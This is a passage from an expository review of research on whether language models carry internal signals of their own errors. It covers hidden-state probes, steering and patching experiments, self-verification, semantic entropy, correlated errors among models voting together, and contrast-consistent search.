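The first copy refused 82% of new prompts of the kind it had trained on. The second, trained on just as many examples, refused only 33%. Errors without a strong association produce similar hidden states, so a model can learn one response to all of them. The hidden states for associated errors vary with the person and overlap with those for correct answers, so the model has no simple pattern to learn.

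The first copy also refused 29.5% of the prompts that the original model had answered correctly. It refused 28% of the prompts that had led to associated errors, so it was no more likely to refuse an associated error than a correct answer.

Such training changes the mix of errors that remain. If the first copy refused at the same rates across all 12,293 prompts, it would answer about 4,800 and get 51% of those right, compared with 29% for the original model. Associated errors would rise from 16% to 43% of the wrong answers. The remaining errors would be harder for a probe to detect than the original ones, so a test on the original mix would overestimate how well the probe works on the trained model.

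### Where output signals fail

Researchers who use probes can reply that average gain is the wrong measure, because a detector that adds little overall may still be valuable if it catches errors that no output signal can. Cheang and colleagues' results offer limited support for this. On Llama's associated errors, the probability of the answer scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while the best probe scored 0.69. But a measure of agreement among five sampled answers, which needs only the output, scored 0.62 in a smaller test. The probe's lead over that measure is modest, and 0.69 is still too weak for reliable use.

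*The Confidence Manifold* makes the strongest case for probes with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Across four models, output signals, including the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked about the answer, scored between 0.44 and 0.64, while probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. On three sets of more ordinary questions, the output signal of one of these models reached 0.93–0.95 and a detector based on hidden states reached 0.91–0.97, so using the hidden states brought little or no benefit. Averaging over all four datasets would hide the large improvement on TruthfulQA.

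However, these probes read answers that the dataset supplied, and Lee and colleagues found that a pattern that marks false statements in supplied text may not mark the model's own mistakes. The wording also gives some indication of which answers are true, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu's word comparison scored 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Length does not explain the result, because a probe based on length alone scored 0.54. The results may differ from those for Cheang and colleagues' associated errors because the training text often contains both a popular misconception and its correction, but rarely corrects a mistake about someone's mother. No study has compared the two kinds of error directly in the same model.

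Better evidence would come from answers that the model gave itself. After Kirin's looped model finished reasoning, a probe helped decide which answers to accept. Of the 70% of answers with the best scores, 92.6% were correct, compared with 88.4% when selection used only text length and token confidence. Adding the probe removed about a third of the accepted errors. By that point, much of the reasoning already stated the conclusion, so the probe was evaluating an answer rather than predicting one.

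On the logic problems, the model with 4 billion weights answered 82 of 1,200 incorrectly, and Villuri and colleagues found that the probe gave the right verdict on 52 of these (63.4%). The probe was correct on 95.0% of all the problems, so it must have been wrong on about 30 of the 1,118 that the model got right. Treating every disagreement between the probe and the model as an alarm would therefore catch 52 of the 82 errors and raise about 30 false alarms. The probe's AUROC is only 0.010 higher than the margin's for this model, but about 63% of its alarms would be genuine.

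## Intervention experiments on whether models use the signal

A parity bit protects a message only if the receiver checks it. On the logic problems, the receiver was a probe that researchers had trained, so its success doesn't show whether any part of the model uses the same signal. Researchers test this by changing hidden states while a model runs and observing the effect on its output. They steer a state by adding a chosen direction to it, patch it by substituting a state from another run, or ablate it by replacing it with an average.

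### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists who study how people judge their own decisions distinguish two kinds of confidence. In a first-order system, the same signal selects an answer and determines the confidence in it. For a language model, that signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. Suppose a model gives "Seine" a probability of 0.5, "Loire" 0.3 and "Rhône" 0.2, and always picks the most probable answer. These probabilities can show that "Seine" is uncertain, but they can't provide a reason to change the answer, because "Seine" is still the most probable. With only two options, the chosen one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the signal can never indicate that the answer is more likely wrong than right.

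A second-order system evaluates a finished answer using a process partly separate from the one that produced it, so it can reject the answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare producing and evaluating an answer to recall and recognition. A person may fail to recall a name and still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. Language models may be able to do something similar, because the hidden states of tokens after the answer can draw on the whole answer, while the state that produced its first token could not. But both processes use the same weights, so a model can produce a falsehood it learned in training and then fail to detect it.

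### Asking a model to check its own trivia answers

Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights, 7,227 trivia questions. The model gave a short answer to each and rated its confidence. They then gave it the question and its answer in a new prompt and asked it to output Y or N for whether the answer was correct. Finally, the model gave a second answer. It always chose the most probable token, so random sampling could not explain an improved second answer.

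The model got 75.5% of the questions right at the first attempt. It endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would reject about 78 of the 245 wrong ones and 15 of the 755 right ones. Most of its rejections are justified, but it misses about two-thirds of its errors, partly because its threshold for answering "yes" is very low, as it was for the model that answered YES to every logic problem. The second attempt raised accuracy to 79.2%. Qwen, a model with 7 billion weights, endorsed 50% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%.

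Gemma rejected wrong answers more readily when they were not its own. On 1,929 of the questions, it endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by another model, 11% of less plausible ones on the same topic and 2% of unrelated ones. The errors closest to the truth were the hardest for Gemma to catch, whereas a CRC's ability to detect an error does not depend on what the data means. These results do not prove that Gemma favours its own answers, because its own wrong answers came only from questions it had got wrong, while many of the invented ones were for questions it had answered correctly.

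Among the wrong answers, the probability of the answer's tokens predicted the model's verdict no better than chance, while the model's stated confidence predicted it with an AUROC of about 0.7. A purely first-order system would not show this pattern. Kumaran and colleagues then trained a probe on the hidden state at the line break right after the answer. Among the wrong answers, the probe predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for token probability and stated confidence combined. The request to check the answer comes after the line break, so the verdict was largely determined before the model received the request.

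This 0.96 measures how well the probe predicts which wrong answers the model will reject. It does not measure how well the probe detects errors, because every answer in that comparison is wrong. A probe could predict the model's verdicts perfectly even if the verdicts were useless. Over all the questions, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the logit margin between Y and N, but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

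The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. Only about a third of these changes produced the right answer, and the output signals did not predict which ones would (0.48). The probe on the line break did better than chance (0.61) but was too weak to rely on. For Qwen, the output signals scored 0.58 and the probe 0.68.

Successful revision was much easier to predict for the invented answers, at 0.81–0.86. But Gemma had already answered most of those questions correctly, so that probe may have been separating questions Gemma could answer from ones it could not. On Gemma's own answers, Kumaran and colleagues controlled for this by sampling 20 answers to each question and measuring how often they were right, and the probe still improved the prediction.

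### Restoring and removing the state after the answer

To test whether the verdict depends on the state at the line break, Kumaran and colleagues first destroyed the information in the answer by replacing each answer token's initial encoding with an average over 100 other questions. They then restored the original hidden state at one position in one layer and left everything else damaged.

They measured the effect with the sensitivity *d*′, the distance in standard deviations between two bell curves that would produce the observed rates of "yes" for right and wrong answers. A value of 0 means the verdicts contain no information about correctness. On the test's 1,000 questions, the undamaged model had a *d*′ of 1.17.

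| State restored | Best layer (of 62) | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.09 |
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | 0.89 |
| Token after the line break | None | about 0.09 |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 |

Restoring the line break recovers 74% of the lost sensitivity, but restoring the next token recovers none of it, even though a probe can also predict the verdict from that token. Information that a probe can read at a position may therefore play no part in the output.

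In the ablation tests, by contrast, overwriting the line break's state with an average in any single layer had almost no effect. Overwriting the state of the last answer token destroyed the model's sensitivity in the early and middle layers. At layer 27, overwriting the answer token's state lowered *d*′ from 1.20 to 0.82, and overwriting both states lowered it to 0.31. The line break therefore seems to hold a copy of information that the answer's last token also carries. Either copy can support the verdict in the middle layers, much as backup attention heads in GPT-2 can take over from other heads.

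The restored state in the patching experiment might simply contain the answer, which later layers could then evaluate from scratch. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) had tested this possibility for the model's stated confidence by moving the line break's state from one question to another. Moving a state from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had smaller effects. If the state contained only the answer, the direction of the change should not depend on how confident the model had been about the question the state came from.

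The same study traced the signal's path by blocking attention between chosen positions. Blocking attention from the position that produces the rating to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% in a control. Blocking that position's attention to the question and answer changed no more ratings than the control did. The model seems to store an evaluation after the answer and read it later. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could also travel through the many tokens in between.

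Steering also supports the second-order account. Adding a high-confidence direction at the line break raised the rating, but steering at the position that generates the answer's first token had no effect. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while the state at the line break explained 38%.

A confidence signal can also affect whether a model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 500 multiple-choice questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. They took the average hidden state for 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones and steered the model with the difference. Steering towards high confidence made it decline less often, and steering the other way made it decline more often. However, they defined confidence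 as the best answer's lead over the option to decline, so steering may partly work by changing that option's score directly. The result is good evidence that the model uses a confidence signal, but the signal could be first-order.

### Four attempts to repair mathematical reasoning

Yuan, Su and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). They trained probes on written solutions to 100 mathematics problems to predict whether the final answer was wrong. For a version of Qwen with 3 billion weights, the probe scored 0.95 on 200 new problems. Predictions based on agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.82, and those based on the model's stated confidence scored 0.67.

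For the other models, the AUROC in cross-validation on the training problems varied widely, from 0.67 for Qwen with 7 billion weights and 0.70 for Llama with 8 billion to 0.98 for Qwen with 72 billion. The 0.98 may be misleading, because that model solved only 33% of the problems, while a version with 1.5 billion weights solved 35%. If many of the larger model's solutions were cut off or in a format that the grading program could not read, a probe at the last token could score well by detecting the cutoff or the format.

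Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal in four ways. They steered the model away from the probe's error direction, used the probe to choose among 12 solutions, asked the model to try again, and patched states from correct solutions into new attempts.

| Intervention | 3B model: without | with | 7B model: without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, best setting | 53% | 56% | 60% | 64% |
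| Probe chooses among 12, compared with a random choice | 56% | 62% | 72% | 70% |
| Majority vote among 12, compared with a random choice | 56% | 75% | 72% | 75% |
| Retrying every problem | 60% | 57% | 70% | 67% |
| Retrying only the wrong answers | 60% | 61% | 70% | 71% |
| Replacing states with those from a correct solution | 65% | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| Mixing the two states equally | 65% | 0% | 33% | 7% |
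| Subtracting the error direction while patching, best setting | 65% | 65% | 33% | 47% |

The fifth row assumes a perfect detector that triggers a retry only when the answer is wrong. Accuracy still rose by just one percentage point, so better detection would hardly have helped. Resending a packet that fails its CRC check can correct the error because the sender still has an intact copy and the noise usually differs the second time. A model that retries a problem has no intact copy, and it may repeat the same mistake.

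Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it indicates errors but cannot correct them. The patching results only weakly support this. An equal mixture did more damage than a complete replacement, which suggests that the mixed states were unlike any the model normally produces. A network can fail on such states whether or not it uses an error signal. The last row shows a gain of 14 points for the 7B model. The percentages in that row would fit a test of only 15 problems, in which case the gain is two problems and may be chance. Even so, the result is not a clear failure.

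### An early warning or a difficult problem

The probe may be detecting hard problems rather than mistakes, since it works almost as well after the first step of a solution, when there may be no mistake yet. On 89 solutions by the 3B model, a probe that read only the state after the first step scored 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the complete solutions. A simple classifier that read the words of the first step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues infer that the model conceals awareness of its errors, but a hard problem would produce the same early signal.

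The probe's failure to choose well among solutions also suggests that its score largely reflects the problem's difficulty. All 12 candidates answer the same problem, so a score that depended only on difficulty would be equal for all of them, and choosing by it would be random. In the 7B model the probe did slightly worse than random choice, and in the 3B model it gained 6 points, compared with 19 for a majority vote. Correct solutions were usually available, since a perfect selector would have reached 88% and 91%.

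Yuan and colleagues also generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, which holds difficulty constant. In the 3B model, wrong solutions had error scores 0.55 standard deviations higher than right ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, compared with 0.95 across different problems. The gap was 0.69 standard deviations for Llama and only 0.13 for Qwen with 14 billion weights. In a version of DeepSeek-R1, wrong solutions scored slightly lower than right ones, though only 14 problems were usable. The probe detects something about individual solutions in some models, but much of its high score probably reflects differences between problems.

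In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target and can return to an earlier state after a bad move. A move is bad if it leaves no way to reach the target without going back. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 10 by 50 is a good start, because 500 − 75 = 425. A computer can check whether the target is still reachable from every state, so the steps can be labelled without relying on the model's final answer.

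They trained a model with only 3 million weights on about a million such searches, after first training it on exploratory ones. By the end of a search, when much of the evidence was already in the text, probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers then steered the model in three ways: with the probe's direction, with the difference between average states for right and wrong searches, and with a direction optimised to make right answers more likely. In the main tests, each on 256 problems, no setting corrected more than 5 answers. The setting based on averages corrected 5 answers but made 4 right ones wrong, and the optimised direction corrected 5 but made 3 wrong. Steering did change how long the searches were and how often the model backtracked.

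### A check that compares digits

Some models contain a working but narrow check for errors. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models word problems with worked solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", and asked whether each solution was valid. They estimated how much each connection in a model contributed to the choice between "valid" and "invalid". Between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on one template.

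Important parts of this circuit were attention heads that compare the digits of the sum with those of the final answer, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. Some respond when the digits match and others when they differ. The model can detect an error when only one of the two numbers is wrong, because the digits then disagree. In a solution that reads "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", both numbers are wrong but their digits match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

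The models did badly on such repeated errors, with success rates from 3% to 41%. A test counted as a success only if the model rejected the wrong solution and accepted the correct version of the same problem. A version of Qwen trained for mathematics fell from 99% on single errors to 3% on repeated ones. All four models completed the sums correctly every time, so an inability to add does not explain the failures.

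Bertolazzi and colleagues trace the failure to the order of the layers. The consistency heads sit mostly in the lower and middle layers, while a probe can read the correct sum only in higher ones (somewhat earlier in one model). The heads therefore compare the digits before the correct sum is available. Both numbers they compare come from the text, so both can contain the same error.

Two interventions support this account. In the first, the researchers took the attention patterns of a few consistency heads from a prompt with a single error, amplified them, and applied them to a prompt with a repeated error. The model then detected many more repeated errors, whereas changing randomly chosen heads did not have this effect. The second intervention showed that the network contained the information needed for a proper check, but in a place where the check could not use it. The researchers added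 the state from layer 22 of a 28-layer Qwen model to layer 1 at the next digit, which raised accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 percentage points with no marked loss on single errors.

The experiments covered only sums of two single-digit numbers in models with up to 3.8 billion weights, and larger models may well check such sums differently. But this is one of the few cases where researchers have found both the part of a model that reads a signal and why it misses certain errors.

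### Decodable information and used information

A model can have the right answer available even in its last layer and still not output it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prompts that assign a word to each of two keys, such as "apple" to the first and "banana" to the second, and later ask for the first key's word. There were about 50 possible words, and filler text separated the parts of the prompt. With 256 tokens of filler, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights got only 20% of the prompts right.

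On the trials where the model chose the wrong word, a probe on the last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with 8% for a probe on a middle layer and 2% for guessing. With 512 tokens of filler, the last-layer probe fell to 39%. In a harder version, the prompt assigned three words to the same key in turn and the model had to recall the first. There the last-layer probe recovered the right word 35% of the time with the shorter filler and 12% with the longer. Many of these mistakes are therefore clear retrieval errors, but the right answer also becomes harder to recover with a linear probe as the filler gets longer.

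Karim and colleagues express the difference in terms of mutual information, *I*(*V*; *H*), which measures how much knowing *H* reduces uncertainty about *V*. Let *V* be the right word, *H* the hidden state where the model answers, and *Y* the word with the highest logit among the candidates. They define

available information = *I*(*V*; *H*)
used information = *I*(*V*; *Y*)

The model computes *Y* from *H*, so by the data-processing inequality, the information it uses about the right word cannot exceed the information available in *H*. The routing efficiency is the ratio of used to available information. It is 1 if the output preserves everything the state contains about the right word and 0 if it preserves nothing.

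Identifying the right word among 50 equally likely ones takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, of information. Fano's inequality converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information. The model chose correctly among the candidates 25.5% of the time, so its choices carried at least 0.6 bits. The probe's 74% accuracy would correspond to at least about 3.3 bits. The comparison is only illustrative, since both figures are lower limits and the probe's covers only trials where the model was wrong.

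Karim and colleagues patched states from successful runs into failed ones to find where the model loses the answer. Late attention layers tended to restore the right word, while feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, tended to corrupt it. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised accuracy from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that distance was the obstacle, but it does not show that the model can use the faint copy the probe reads, because the restatements supply a fresh copy.

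A decodable right answer becomes an error signal only if something compares it with the word the model is about to output. The arithmetic detector with two probes made this comparison from outside the model. Karim and colleagues found no sign of such a comparison inside the model, but they did not test for one.

### Why the interventions disagree

The positive and negative results mostly concern different outcomes. Kumaran and colleagues changed a verdict or confidence rating on an existing answer, whereas Yuan and colleagues and Nwadike and colleagues tried to make the model produce a better answer. A parity bit can reveal an error but contains too little information to correct it. Similarly, a model may be able to use a signal to judge an answer but not to solve the problem. The researchers did not train the model to act on the signal in any of these experiments, and doing so might change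 the outcome.

The effect of steering also depends on its direction. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering along a probe's direction corrected none of the false answers of seven models at any of six strengths. But the direction that best reveals an error may not be the one that changes it. In the earlier example, the hidden state held the numbers *s* + *t* and *t*, where *s* indicated an error and *t* the topic. The best probe for *s* subtracts the second number from the first. Steering against that probe lowers the first number and raises the second, which changes both the topic and the error signal. Changing *s* alone requires changing only the first number.

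In two studies, a signal could be read from a model's hidden states, but intervening on it did little or nothing to prevent false answers. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction in the hidden states separated invented names from real ones with an AUROC of 1, but steering along it hardly affected whether the model made things up about them. Turning that direction by 15 degrees towards one associated with refusal raised the refusal rate on a difficult test from 13% to 60%. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts on which a model gave a false answer in place of a true one. Removing the probe's direction restored the true answer in none of them, but removing a direction tied to the false word restored it in 11. Testing only the probe's direction would have missed that some answers could be recovered by changing the model's internal states.

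An intervention can also fail for technical reasons. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes steering a model towards a different answer at the position where it gives the answer. If the method worked anywhere, it should have worked there, but it changed none of 400 answers. The paper therefore treats its steering results as uninterpretable, not as evidence that the model ignores the signal. The studies by Yuan and Nwadike and their colleagues would be easier to interpret with a similar test that checks whether the same kind of steering changes something it is known to control.

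A signal that the model uses can also look unused if the model holds a second copy of it. When Kumaran and colleagues overwrote the state at the line break, the model's verdicts stayed the same. That state's effect showed only when they also overwrote the state at the answer's last token, which held the other copy.

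## Checks that compare several answers or outside evidence

Besides using the redundancy inside a single run of a network, people can add redundancy from outside, as engineers do, by asking a model the same question several times, asking it in opposite forms, or comparing its answer with a document. These methods are closer to real codes than a probe is, because someone chooses the rule before seeing the answer. But extra copies of a message help only if the same error doesn't affect all of them.

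### Asking three times

A repetition code sends each bit three times, so its codewords are 000 and 111. These differ in all three bits, so the receiver can either correct one flip by majority vote or detect up to two flips without correcting them. Asking a model the same yes-or-no question three times and taking the majority answer is similar. Suppose each answer is wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, exactly two answers are wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%, and all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.8%, so the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If the errors are fully shared, all three answers are the same, and the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

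A cautious user can accept only unanimous answers, which uses the code for detection instead of correction.

| Errors | Majority is wrong | All three agree | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 52% | 1.5% |
| Fully shared | 20% | 100% | 20% |

In both rows, as in the code, at least one answer must be wrong if two answers to a yes-or-no question differ. How strongly agreement suggests that the answers are right depends on the noise.

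Repeated answers from one model are rarely independent, because its error rate varies from question to question. Suppose a model answers a particular question correctly 40% of the time. A majority vote over three samples is then right 35% of the time, and over nine samples 27%, so more samples make the result worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered the accuracy of the small models it tested in this way on more than half of a set of hard science questions.

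Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how close such answers are to being copies of each other. They had 28 models accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions, and collected 174,384 votes. When one model judged the same item several times with random sampling, the median correlation between the underlying judgements was 1.00. A majority of three votes from the same model was hardly better than a single vote. Voting helps models that write out long solutions more than models that give only a verdict, because long solutions have more room to vary.

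### Semantic entropy

Counting votes is harder when a model answers in its own words. "The Loire" and "It's the Loire" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore compare meanings. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model makes this judgement.
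3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where *P*(*c*) is the share of the probability that falls in group *c*:

semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

In a simpler version that works almost as well, *P*(*c*) is the share of the ten answers that fall in the group. If seven answers name the Loire and three name the Seine, the entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if each has a different meaning.

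The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed over the exact wording scored 0.691, and a logistic regression on the model's final hidden state scored 0.687. The regression was trained on only 400 questions per dataset, so it was probably weaker than the best probes described earlier. Still, semantic entropy needed no labelled errors, and the regression did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset.

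The grouping step can fail. A model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. Both answers were right, but the method counted them as two different meanings and raised a false alarm.

Consistent errors are a more basic problem. If a model learned from its training text that the Seine is the longest river in France, it will give that answer all ten times and the entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method is unsuited to such errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted them by finding questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. For a version of Llama with 8 billion weights, semantic entropy detected inconsistent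 errors with an AUROC of 0.88 and consistent ones with 0.46. The low score on consistent errors follows almost directly from their definition, since Tan and colleagues selected them for their lack of disagreement. A probe on the hidden states, which does not depend on disagreement, also did worse on consistent errors, with its AUROC falling from 0.92 to 0.79.

High agreement can thus be weak evidence that an answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from a family of OpenAI models. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Some of this agreement was related to the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, a smaller model's majority answer stayed the same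 for only 35% of the questions. The answer key may also have been wrong for a few questions.

Models that reason before they answer repeat their mistakes more often, so comparing their answers is less likely to expose the mistakes they make. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen models that can answer with or without written reasoning, using the same weights. In all ten combinations of model and dataset, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, that chance rose from 38% to 51%. Voting remained useful because the models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

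### Errors that different models share

Different models often give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers can miss errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the published answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

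Random choice is too low a baseline for shared errors, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others and even unrelated models would tend to choose it. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how likely each wrong answer was to be chosen. The 38 models in their study still shared more errors than expected. The excess was smaller for pairs whose writing differed more in structure, as measured by how well a compression program could shorten the two models' texts together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the excess fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar.

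Statisticians express the loss from shared errors as an effective number of voters. If *n* voters have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the average of their errors varies as much as that of

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent voters. However large *n* becomes, *n*_eff never exceeds 1/ρ.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to language models that judge which of two responses is better. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent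 judges would. For two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, that factor would raise the rate of joint errors from 0.6% to about 5%.

Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, *n*_eff rose to 3.8, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

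Voting catches fewer errors when models tend to be wrong on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

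Li and Hai derived how much error remains in even the largest committee. In their model, a voter's judgement of a case is the sum of a shared part and a private part,

√ρ *W* + √(1 − ρ) ε

where *W* and ε both follow a standard bell curve. The voter errs when the sum exceeds a cutoff *z*, and *z* = Φ⁻¹(*p*) gives each voter an accuracy of *p*. In a very large committee the private parts cancel out, so the majority errs whenever √ρ *W* alone exceeds *z*. This happens with probability

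Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judgements behind the votes, which is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. Li and Hai estimated ρ at about 0.6 for open models from different families. With that value and *p* = 0.8, the formula gives an error rate of 13.9% for an unlimited number of voters, compared with 10.4% for three independent ones.

A second model can still be useful, particularly on questions without fixed options. Tan and colleagues found that when one Qwen model consistently gave the same wrong answer, a larger Llama model consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6% of cases. They therefore had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states too. In one test on consistent errors, a probe on the 7-billion-weight answering model scored 0.825 and a probe on a 3-billion-weight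 Llama model scored 0.813, but together they reached 0.845. Since the smaller model was no better at judging the answers, the gain must have come from the two probes missing different errors.

### A statement and its negation

A parity check tests a relation between a message's bits instead of repeating the message. Logic supplies similar relations between statements. Exactly one of "cats are mammals" and "cats are not mammals" is true, so if we write 1 for true and 0 for false, the only valid pairs are 10 and 01. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which uses this rule to train a probe without labels showing which answers are right.

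For each yes-or-no question, the method runs the model once on the question followed by "Yes" and once on the question followed by "No", and records both hidden states. It subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. A linear probe then turns the two states into *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all questions:

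loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything. The second term prevents this by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to zero.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
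| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same loss, so training does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the better result.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probe answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own outputs, adjusted for their bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. In another test, starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed at about 83%. The results suggested that a rule of logic could replace labelled errors, much as a receiver can use linearity to work out Hamming's checks from codewords alone.

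### Why any feature can pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any rule *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

*p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*

The first term of the loss is then [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0. Since *h* is either 0 or 1, one of *h* and 1 − *h* is 0, so the second term is also 0. The loss can't be negative, so this probe is optimal, and its answer to every question is *h*.

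The rule checks each pair of bits separately. Flipping both bits of a pair turns 10 into 01, which is also valid, so the error is undetectable. With 100 questions, 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers satisfy every check, and only one of them is entirely correct.

A second theorem covers probes that output probabilities between 0 and 1. Such a probe can be made to give any chosen set of answers by replacing *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻ wherever it disagrees with them. This leaves the first term of the loss unchanged, because *p*⁺ + *p*⁻ stays the same distance from 1. The second term is also unchanged in a version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically.

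The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express every rule, or that training would find a useless one when a truthful one is available. Farquhar and colleagues tested that separately with film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and in many training runs it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt mentioned the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probe learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's.

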